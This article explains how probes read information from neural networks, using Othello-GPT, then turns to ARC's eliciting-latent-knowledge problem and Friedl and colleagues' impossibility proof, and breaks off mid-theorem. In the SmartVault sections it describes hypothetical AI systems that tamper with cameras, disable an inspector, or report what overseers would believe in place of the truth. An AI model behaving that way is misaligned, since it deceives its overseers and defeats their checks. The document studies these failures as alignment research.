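# Probes trained on human labels and the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

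## How does a probe read a board position from a model, and where do its labels come from?

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers, and nobody writes these numbers by hand or knows in advance what they represent. Researchers often use a probe to find out. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, while the network stays fixed. If a simple classifier predicts the fact well on new examples, the numbers encode it in an accessible form.

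An AI system may have and use information that its ordinary outputs don't reveal to the people who question it. AI safety researchers call this information latent knowledge, and they call the problem of getting at it "eliciting latent knowledge". A probe looks promising for this because it bypasses the system's answers. But a probe learns from examples, and a person or procedure, called the labeller, has to give each example a label, which is the answer the probe should give. Labellers can be wrong, and on questions about what an advanced system's actions will lead to, they may be wrong in the very cases where the system has better information.

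That difficulty does not arise in the board game Othello, because a few lines of code give the correct label for every square of every position.

### From activations to a prediction

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes a sequence through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector of numbers, called activations, for each position in the sequence. In the Othello model that this section follows, each such vector $x$ has 512 entries.

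A linear probe uses $x$ in the simplest way available: it gives each entry a weight and adds up. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of the same Othello model, describes linear probing as a supervised method for finding the directions in a model's activations that go with particular classes. "Supervised" means that the method needs labels. For a yes/no question the usual choice is logistic regression:

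$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights with the same number of entries as $x$, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, so we can treat $p$ as the probability of "yes". Geometrically, the probe measures how far $x$ lies along the direction $w$ and outputs "yes" if that distance exceeds a threshold.

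Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes close to the labels. With $y_i = 1$ for yes and $y_i = 0$ for no, over $n$ examples, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

For a single example, the gradient of this loss with respect to $w$ is $(p - y)\,x$. If the probe outputs 0.3, the next training step moves $w$ towards $x$ when the label is 1 and away from $x$ when the label is 0. The label $y$ is the only term that specifies what the probe should detect. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is correct or on what the network does with $x$, so a wrong label changes $w$ by the same rule as a correct one.

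When there are three possible answers, as for an Othello square, the weight vector becomes a matrix $W$ with one set of weights per answer. The softmax function then turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to one: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$.

A probe with hundreds of weights can fit coincidental patterns in its training examples, so researchers report its performance on a test set held out from training. The simplest measure is accuracy, or its complement, the error rate. Both depend on how common each answer is. A probe that always outputs "no" is 95 percent accurate if 95 percent of the right answers are no. For yes/no questions, many studies therefore use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half. Suppose two positives score 0.9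 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The probe that always outputs "no" gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC needs correct labels as much as accuracy does, because the labels determine which examples are positive.

### A model that sees only moves

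In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs flip colour. A move in one corner can change squares on the far side of the board, and a disc may flip many times during a game.

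In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue Othello games. The training data gave each game only as a list of the squares played, such as F4 or D6, without the board, the colours or the rules. The vocabulary had 60 squares because the four central ones are full at the start. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the trained model's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for the same network before training.

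Memorising games could not explain this. Four opening moves are possible, and Li and colleagues trained another copy on games from which they had removed every one that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible play. The error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02 percent. So the model might have been keeping track of the board, and they went looking for it with probes, in these steps:

1. Feed the model a partial game and save its activation vector after each layer.
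2. Have a program replay the same moves under the rules of Othello and write down, for each of the 64 squares, whether it is black, white or empty. These are the labels.
3. Put 80 percent of the pairs of activations and labels into a training set and keep 20 percent back.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer and measure its errors on the pairs kept back.

Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 53 percent. The linear probes' lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent they reached on an untrained network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the error rate fell to 1.7 percent at the seventh layer. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe's error rate stayed above 25 percent. They concluded that the model had a representation of the board and that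 this representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

A known worry about that conclusion was that a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model's activations. This is a particular concern for Othello because the list of moves fully determines the board, so a large enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and replay the game. The untrained network is a partial control, since the same nonlinear probe could not recover the board from its activations. But the trained network may still have represented only simpler features, which the probe combined to compute the board.

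### Black and white, mine and yours

Othello-GPT turned out to represent discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 white. The colours swap, but the pattern is the same relative to the player about to move. The model plays both sides, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

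A linear probe that Nanda trained only on odd moves, or only on even moves, was nearly perfect on those moves. It also worked fairly well on the other half once he flipped its answers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then compared linear probes on all moves, changing only the labels. The probes reached about 75 percent accuracy on 1,000 held-out games with black/white/empty labels and 99.6 percent with mine/yours/empty labels.

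A little algebra shows why the choice of labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = +1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = +1$. Suppose the activations carry $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another. A linear probe for colour can then compute only a score of the form $f(m,t) = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$. To get black right it needs $f(1,1) > 0$ and $f(-1,-1) > 0$, and to get white right it needs $f(1,-1) < 0$ and $f(-1,1) < 0$. But

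$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2\gamma = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1),$$

so the same number would have to be positive and negative. No weights can do it. A nonlinear probe has no such limit, and Nanda suspects that the original one simply learned to combine "whose turn is it" with "whose disc is it".

This also helps explain the 75 percent. A linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones regardless of colour. Slightly under half of all squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified those correctly and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 74 percent.

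In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a model of the same design and found the same gap. The table compares their error rates using mine/yours labels (the bottom row) to Li and colleagues' results using black/white labels. It gives percentages for every second layer.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
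| Linear, black/white, untrained network | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| Linear, black/white | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Nonlinear, black/white | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at the board would describe the pieces as black and white, but that was the wrong description for this model. Experts could not settle the question by reasoning alone either. Nanda reports that before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both the original paper and the later one, thought it was truly nonlinear.

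Both the black/white labels and the mine/yours labels were correct, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set into the other. An error rate of 20 to 25 percent therefore had to come from a problem with the probe or with the researchers' idea of what the model represents. If people had filled in the squares from memory, the natural explanation would have been that they mislabelled a fifth of them, and the researchers might have stopped looking. Correct labels also made the rise to over 99 percent accuracy with mine/yours labels convincing, because the remaining error could be measured.

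### Changing the board inside the model

High accuracy still leaves a gap, because a probe finds correlations. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They picked a square, chose a new state for it (white to black, say), and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe gave the new board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

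This edit changes the activations while keeping the probe's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Later layers tended to undo a single edit, so the researchers repeated it at each layer from the fourth onward and then let the model finish its computation.

If the model uses this representation of the board, its moves should now be legal on $B'$ and not on the original board. The researchers took the model's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so the model cannot have seen it in training. The average for these was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

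The mine/yours directions simplify the edit to a single addition at each layer. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc from the board, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The program that implements the rules has now done three jobs. It supplied the labels for training the probes and the answers for scoring them on held-out games. It also worked out which moves would be legal on boards that existed only in an edited activation vector, which was necessary for judging whether an edit had worked. A labeller may be able to do one of these jobs and not another. Scoring on held-out games is also a weaker check than it seems when the same labeller supplied the training labels. If the program had a bug and never flipped discs along diagonals,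 its test labels would contain the same mistake as its training labels, and a probe that learned the buggy board would get a perfect score.

### How the finding stands now

Researchers have kept returning to Othello-GPT, partly because the correct answers are easy to get. The mine/yours result has held up well. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains models on several variants of the game at once and again finds that linear probes recover mine, yours and empty for each variant, though somewhat less well in early layers and in the mixed models.

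In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied what the model does after it has computed the board. They fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the state of the squares, and found that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 follow compact rules of the form "this square is empty, that one is theirs, the next is mine". They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched a particular line of discs. Away from the centre of the board, the move made legal by that line fell below 1 percent of its original probability in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent when a different line made the move legal. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their rules describe. But in most cases the move kept a good part of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms remain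 undiscovered.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a model organizes its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and tested whether a linear map could align one model's activations with another's. The similarity scores reached 97.2 percent, which they consider stronger evidence for a board representation than probing gives. This seems to overstate the evidence, because two models' activations can align without either matching the board, and the comparison uses no board labels. The aligned models were also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top move in the random-play games was still illegal between 27 and 38 percent of the time.

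*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint, compares probe scores with a "floor", the accuracy available from simple facts about the input. For Othello, the floor uses who last placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and ignores flips. This gives 80 percent accuracy on black/white labels. The linear black/white probe gets 74 percent, which is far above chance but is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine/yours probe gets 99 percent, against a floor of 81 percent. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board therefore comes mostly from the mine/yours probes and the interventions.

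### Decodable, used, believed

When a probe succeeds, the information is decodable: someone can get it out. It does not follow that the model uses it. Hazineh and colleagues have the clearest example. They trained a model with a single layer, and a linear probe could recover its board state with about 90 percent accuracy, yet editing that board state had no effect on its choice of move. In their eight-layer model, edits worked in the middle layers and did nothing in the last two, where the probe's accuracy was close to its peak. They suggest that by then the model has already taken what it needs and the board information is left over. (A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, since later layers can sometimes repair the damage.)

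A model can also rely only partly on its board representation. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, so it must have some shortcut. Editing the board representation still changed its moves in those positions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model uses the board there too.

A model can represent and use a claim without believing it. For example, a language model continuing a detective story in which the inspector suspects the wrong man needs to represent the inspector's theory to write the inspector's next line well. A probe could find that theory in the activations, and editing it there would change the inspector's dialogue, but it still would not be the model's own account of who did it. Othello-GPT offers little help in studying this distinction because there is only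 one board and nobody in the data holds a mistaken view of it, whereas text written by people contains many mistaken views.

### Where labels come from when there is no rule book

Most interesting questions have no program that computes the answer. The next best source of labels is recorded fact, such as places on a map, dates of birth, and statements that someone has looked up. The people who compile these records make errors, but anyone who doubts an entry can check it. Records work well for training and scoring probes, but they help less with interventions, because no reference work lists everything that would follow if, for example, Lyon were in Portugal.

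Garg reexamines several probing studies of this type, including one by Marks and Tegmark (2023) on true and false statements. For statements that compare numbers ("larger than", "smaller than"), a classifier given only the wording reaches 97 to 99 percent accuracy, so a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that it detects more than wording. Transfer to a different subject is stronger evidence. Probes trained on the number comparisons were 97 percent accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier was at chance.

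Checked facts also let researchers find a probe's failures, much as the Othello program did. In the same study, a probe trained on statements about cities and tested on those statements with "not" inserted was 75 percent accurate on the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, but only 37 percent accurate, which is below chance, on the 70-billion-parameter version. On the larger model, the probe had evidently picked up something that goes with truth in plain statements and tends to go with falsehood in negated ones. Researchers could detect this because they knew which cities are in which countries.

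Often no rule or record can supply labels for the consequences of an AI system's actions. For example, a system might propose a change to a hospital's drug-ordering software, and we might want to know whether the change will harm patients over the coming year. Reviewers can read the proposal, run some tests and make a judgement, which becomes the label. Later events sometimes show who was right, but a harm that nobody notices never enters the records. In the meantime, we have to use the reviewers' judgements both to train the probe and to test it. If the probe has become a human simulator, meaning that its answers follow what a person would conclude from the available evidence, it will agree with those judgements on the test set too.

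## Why might a probe trained on human judgements report what people would conclude?

The phrase "human simulator" comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ran no experiments. They imagined an AI system with an added component that people train to answer questions about the system, and concluded that perfect training scores would not be enough to make the component's later answers trustworthy. The component could be much larger than a linear probe, which matters for part of the argument, but the difficulty with labels is the same.

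### The SmartVault

The imaginary system runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has a camera, many other sensors and a large number of actuators (parts that the system can move or switch). The owner can watch the camera but can't work out how to combine the actuators to stop a clever thief. The AI does that, and it chooses its actions as follows:

1. A trained model, called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the footage that the camera should record next.
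2. People watch predicted footage and judge how good the result looks. Another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

People only have to judge the outcome shown on camera, so the system can use plans that are too complicated for them to follow. But suppose one plan stops the thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. If both plans lead to the same predicted footage, people will give them the same rating, and the search won't favor the plan that stops the thief.

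More cameras would make this failure harder to bring about. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor at once, and because the owner would then be in an arms race with the security system. Sending a person to look only adds another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates that person and writes the inspection report itself.

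The predictor may have information that the owner lacks. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, it has presumably taken the covering into account. The paper therefore adds a second output, called the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal computation and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer. If those answers matched the predictor's internal model of events, the owner could reject any plan for which the answer was no, without understanding how the theft would work.

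The obvious way to train the reporter is to use only scenes that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI operates the actuators, so people can follow everything it does, and its tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for them to notice. The reporter is then meant to keep answering correctly once a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

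### Two ways to compute an answer

To show how the hope could fail, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, with an arrow from one node to another when the second depends on the first. Each node has probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once we observe some nodes, we can calculate the probabilities of the other nodes' values, which is called inference.

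Suppose the owner's net has a node for whether the diamond is in the room, $D$, and an arrow from it to a node for whether the camera shows a diamond, $I$. The owner thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the diamond stays put. If it were gone, the owner thinks there would be one chance in a thousand that the camera would show it anyway. On seeing a diamond in the footage, the owner should conclude

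$$P(D \mid I) = \frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.001} \approx 0.99999.$$

The predictor's net has nodes that the owner's net lacks. Suppose that, given this action sequence, the predictor assigns a 98 percent probability to a thief taping a photograph over the lens and leaving with the diamond.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the desired reporter the direct translator. It converts the predictor's probabilities for its own nodes into values for the owner's nodes. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space that records what is there, while a person has one node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator then only has to find the points where the diamond is and look up which of the person's categories they fall into. In our case, it would give a 2 percent chance that the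 diamond is still in the room.

The human simulator takes from the predictor only what a person would see, which is the footage so far, the actions and the predicted footage, and then makes the inferences that person would make. Its answer is 99.999 percent. The direct translator fills in the owner's net with what the owner should believe, given what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator fills it in with what the owner would believe.

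The authors acknowledge that a real neural network predictor would be a mess of heuristics, special-purpose models and other things rather than a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that some predictors might reason like a Bayes net about some parts of the world, and that it would be odd for a training method to work on messy predictors and fail on tidy ones. They therefore treat the Bayes net as an easy case that any good method should handle.

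ARC's announcement of the report calls learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what the mapping should be or why one should exist, though they can for particular cases. One case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects, one of which has five cells and moves diagonally. To estimate how likely it is that such an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history of the grid that has the matching pattern of cells there. The human simulator turns each history into counts, works out what people would infer from those counts,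 and reports that. Both procedures are exact enough to write as code, so the distinction between them doesn't depend on anything vague about diamonds or rooms.

### Why correct labels don't decide between them

The report's appendix gives the training loss in pseudocode. At each step, a person sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, and asks a question they think has a clear answer. The reporter answers from the predictor's internal state. The person then assigns a loss to the answer using only the footage, the actions and the question, so whether the diamond is really there affects the loss only through what the person can see.

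In scenes that people understand completely, what they conclude is true. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers, and they get the same loss. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would find the human simulator. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they consider that enough reason to distrust the method. (If people make consistent mistakes, the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.)

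Infinitely many functions fit any training set, but most of them are of little concern. For example, a reporter could answer correctly until 2022 and then answer "banana" to everything. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets such cases aside because ordinary regularisation (techniques that steer training towards simpler functions) should exclude them. The human simulator is different because it is a systematic procedure that explains every label. In one sense it explains them better than the direct translator does, since people produced the labels by looking at footage and drawing conclusions.

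*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with causal diagrams. In its example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from a station's reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but nobody measures sunshine, so they have no record of it to check answers against. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. Sunshine can affect the objective only through the measurements it influences.

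Better access to the data would not always help people. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator gets the same data as the drone's AI but can't interpret the raw LiDAR points, so the AI may know the shapes of nearby objects much better. In other cases the AI has data that people lack, just as the astronomer Johann Galle could see Neptune through a telescope while others had to infer its position from the orbit of Uranus.

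### A thousand scenes before and after

Suppose we train a reporter on 1,000 scenes. In 800 the diamond stays in place and the camera shows it, and in 200 someone takes it and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The camera image is accurate in every scene, so the direct translator and the human simulator both score 100 percent. They would do the same on a held-out test set of similar scenes.

A stronger AI then takes over the actuators, and we look at another 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a theft that nobody could detect from the footage.

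| Later scenes | Number | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | 700 | diamond | present | present |
| Visible theft | 200 | empty pedestal | stolen | stolen |
| Undetectable theft | 100 | diamond | stolen | present |

The direct translator gets all 1,000 scenes right. The human simulator gets 900 right and misses all 100 undetectable thefts. Those are the cases for which people needed a reporter, since they could already see the visible thefts for themselves, and on them the human simulator does no better than the camera. Its overall scores still look respectable. Its accuracy is 90 percent, and its AUROC for thefts of all kinds is 0.83, because the 200 visible thefts rank above all 700 scenes in which the diamond stays and the 100 undetectable ones tie with those scenes.

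If the same people grade the later scenes from the footage, the ranking reverses. They mark the 100 undetectable thefts as "present", so the human simulator gets 1,000 out of 1,000 and the direct translator gets 900. A team that chose the reporter with the higher score would choose the wrong one, and might spend time trying to fix the direct translator's 100 "false alarms".

The errors are also a problem for a system that plans, because they can lead the owner to approve thefts. If the owner approves every plan for which the human simulator's answer is "present", 800 plans go through and one in eight is a theft, even without any selection. A search for the best-looking footage could easily favour tampering, because a photograph of a diamond looks perfect whatever happens in the room. The fraction of undetectable thefts among the plans the system carries out could then be much higher than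 one in eight.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder then explains what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection works, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another proposal.

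In the round above, the proposal is to train on scenes that people understand, the possible world is one where the model and the human use different Bayes nets, and the bad reporter is the human simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers richer training data and penalties meant to make the human simulator score worse in training, but finds no proposal that works in the worst case.

One imagined failure is enough to reject a proposal, which is a much higher standard than engineers usually apply. The main reason is a fear that methods that rely on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after the systems become superhuman in important areas. There may be little warning, since nobody can study the failure properly before such systems exist. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano made the related argument that most techniques for preventing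 an AI from strategically deceiving people depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. He wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out. Another reason is that researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

The drawback of this standard is that the argument doesn't show how often training produces human simulators. The SmartVault case would be equally valid if they turned up in most training runs or in none. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that optimists could be right to expect ordinary training on easy questions to generalise honestly, even for very capable systems. They also didn't regard the problem as hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

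Friedl and colleagues have since formalised the negative result, proving that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Like the earlier result, theirs doesn't show how likely training is to produce an honest agent. Other recent work uses the original framing, including *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains language models under several strengths of oversight in the hope that they generalise to a stronger one. ARC's own research now centres on estimating, from a model's weights, how often the model would do something catastrophic, according to a member of the group in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The same member calls telling "make the world good" apart from "make the user think the world is good" a real technical problem, but says ARC has recently spent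 very little time on that part of the agenda.

### When does a model know something?

The breaker has to show more than a wrong answer. The model must understand the question, the answer must be unambiguously wrong, and the model must know that it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. They offer a list of features that together strongly suggest that a model knew the right answer. Applied to the stolen diamond, it goes roughly like this:

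1. The question is about something definite in the world, and its meaning is clear both here and in the training examples. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies.
2. The right and wrong answers are very different.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. A diamond on a pedestal normally shows up on camera.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where they can tell what happened.
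5. The thing matters for the model's original task, so that the best prediction depends on it.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the thing, and this tracking is part of why the model predicts well.
7. In the case at hand, that same feature makes the model's output much better than it would be if the wrong answer were true.

These are not necessary conditions, and the authors leave the final decision to human judgement. They think this is good enough for now because existing proposals fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

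The sixth item requires the model to use the information, not just hold it in a form that can be decoded. The board representation in the eight-layer Othello-GPT meets this requirement. Editing the representation in the single-layer Othello model had no effect, so that one fails it.

The seventh item is hard to apply to the SmartVault. If the thief had taped the photograph over the lens but left the diamond where it was, the camera would have recorded the same footage, so the predictor's output would have been just as good. The comparison works better for a question about the camera. If the thief had taken the diamond and left the lens uncovered, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and a prediction of a diamond would have been badly wrong. Accurate predictions are therefore good evidence that the predictor tracks the tampering, but weaker evidence that it tracks where the diamond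 is afterwards. Tracking the diamond would help it predict more if the training footage included cases where the photograph later fell down. The requirement is only for "some kind of counterfactual", which allows the better comparison, but anyone claiming that a real model knows something would have to choose which counterfactual to use.

They also limit the questions to ones that already make sense to people, and call this "narrow" elicitation. In one of their borderline cases, people blame disease on miasma, or bad air, but their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests at a party catch flu, the AI should probably answer that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern that people call by that name. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not give that answer. They wouldn't count a different answer in either case as a clear failure of a training method, because the word "miasma"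 is too confused for the question to have an unambiguous right answer.

Another approach looks only at behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's latent belief about a case from many of its responses. For the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the inferred belief's predictive performance. This suggests that the models' responses are fairly coherent, but it can't show whether a model has information that none of its responses reflect.

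### The same argument for a probe

To apply the argument to a probe, let $z$ be the true state of the world, with $z = +1$ if the diamond is present and $-1$ if it is gone. Let $o$ be what people can observe, $h(o)$ the label they give after observing it, and $a$ the network's activations. A probe $g$ learns from $n$ pairs of activations and labels by minimising

$$L(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(a_i),\, h(o_i)\big),$$

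where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The true state $z$ doesn't appear in this formula. Write $\hat z(a)$ for the network's own estimate of the state, and $\hat h(a)$ for whatever the activations contain about the conclusion people would reach. A direct translator outputs $\hat z(a)$ and a human simulator outputs $\hat h(a)$. If the two are equal on every training example, so are the losses.

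For a linear probe we can see what happens next in a toy case. Suppose the activations consist of two features along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one:

$$a = \hat z\, u + c\,\hat h\, v,$$

where $c > 0$ is the size of the "people would conclude" feature relative to the other. Take a probe with weights $w = \alpha u + \beta v$ and no constant term. Its score is $w \cdot a = \alpha \hat z + c\beta \hat h$. In training $\hat z = \hat h$, so the score is $(\alpha + c\beta)\hat z$, and the labels constrain only the sum $\alpha + c\beta$. They don't determine how much of the score comes from each feature.

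If the weights start at zero, gradient descent fills that gap. Each step adds a multiple of $a$ to the weights, and every training $a$ is a multiple of $u + cv$. So $\beta = c\alpha$ throughout, with $\alpha > 0$ once the probe fits the labels. On an undetectable theft, $\hat z = -1$ and $\hat h = +1$, which gives

$$w \cdot a = -\alpha + c^2\alpha = \alpha\,(c^2 - 1).$$

The probe outputs "present" if $c > 1$ and "stolen" if $c < 1$. The outcome therefore depends on which feature is larger in the network, even if all 1,000 training labels are correct. Real activations have many more directions, and real training has other settings that matter, but I see no reason why the labels would be more informative in practice.

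The size of the reporter matters too. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a reporter that learns to simulate people on its own. They mention that it might instead reuse a model of people that the predictor already contains, but treat this as the less fundamental case. For linear probes, the second case matters more, because a weighted sum can't work through a person's reasoning. A linear probe can be a human simulator only if the network has already computed the human conclusion, or something close to it. In the SmartVault, "the picture shows a diamond" would be close enough. For the hospital's drug-ordering software, it might be a feature that represents whether the proposal looks careful and passes the usual tests. Christiano and colleagues briefly consider finding a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron by mistake, and suggest that researchers might rule it out by looking at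 how the neuron relates to others.

The argument for probes rests on these premises:

1. **The model has better information.** In some cases where people would be wrong, the activations contain the right answer. If they don't, there is no latent knowledge to elicit.
2. **The probe can read it.** A direct translator exists among the functions that the probe can compute. Black/white labels in Othello show how a linear probe can fail here even when the information is present and the labels are correct.
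3. **The probe can also read the human conclusion.** The activations contain what people would conclude, or a good stand-in for it, in a form simple enough for the probe.
4. **Labels depend only on what people can observe.** Nobody has a source of labels that gives the truth in cases where people would be fooled.
5. **The training examples don't separate the two.** Wherever people supplied a label, their conclusion was right, or the label followed their mistake.
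6. **The two come apart in use.** Later cases include some where people would be wrong, and those cases matter.
7. **Training doesn't reliably favour the direct translator.** Nothing about the probe, the optimiser or the network makes the model's own account the dependable choice when both fit the labels.

If all seven premises hold, a probe with a perfect score might still be a human simulator, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. We would need a stronger last premise to predict that the probe will be a human simulator: that training actively favours the human conclusion. In the toy case this means $c > 1$. Researchers can only find out whether anything like it holds in real networks by studying them.

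## Can the labels themselves tell the two readings apart?

Correct labels on scenes that people understand fit both a direct translator and a human simulator, so training on them could produce either one. Mistaken labels can favor the human simulator, because when a mistake makes the two give different answers, the label matches the human simulator's.

### A proof for correct labels

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that correct feedback can't guarantee an honest agent. The diagrams are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which measure how well the agent has done. An arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent sees the node's value before deciding. A change in the world, such as a wind gauge jamming at zero, appears as a new probability distribution for one or more nodes. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every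 such change, and it is "robustly capable" if the policy always has the highest expected utility.

One of their examples is a model that judges whether a piece of code is correct. Let $Y$ be whether the code is correct, $x$ what the model sees, $D$ its answer, and $E$ the verdict of the engineer who checks it. The training reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. The answer is truthful if $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the model itself considers most probable,

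$$D = \arg\max_y P_A(Y = y \mid x),$$

where $P_A$ stands for the model's own picture of the world.

Honest answers can be false. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make a wrong call while reporting his best guess. A referee with perfect linesmen can also make an honest mistake if he wrongly believes they were bribed and overrules a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide if what the agent sees determines the answer and the agent is capable enough. Under those conditions, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, which is why training on correct labels looks promising.

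Their Theorem 5.2 concerns what happens outside training. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions available for training, and suppose the engineer makes no mistakes there:

$$\arg\max_y P_\sigma(E = y \mid x) = \arg\max_y P_\sigma(Y = y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

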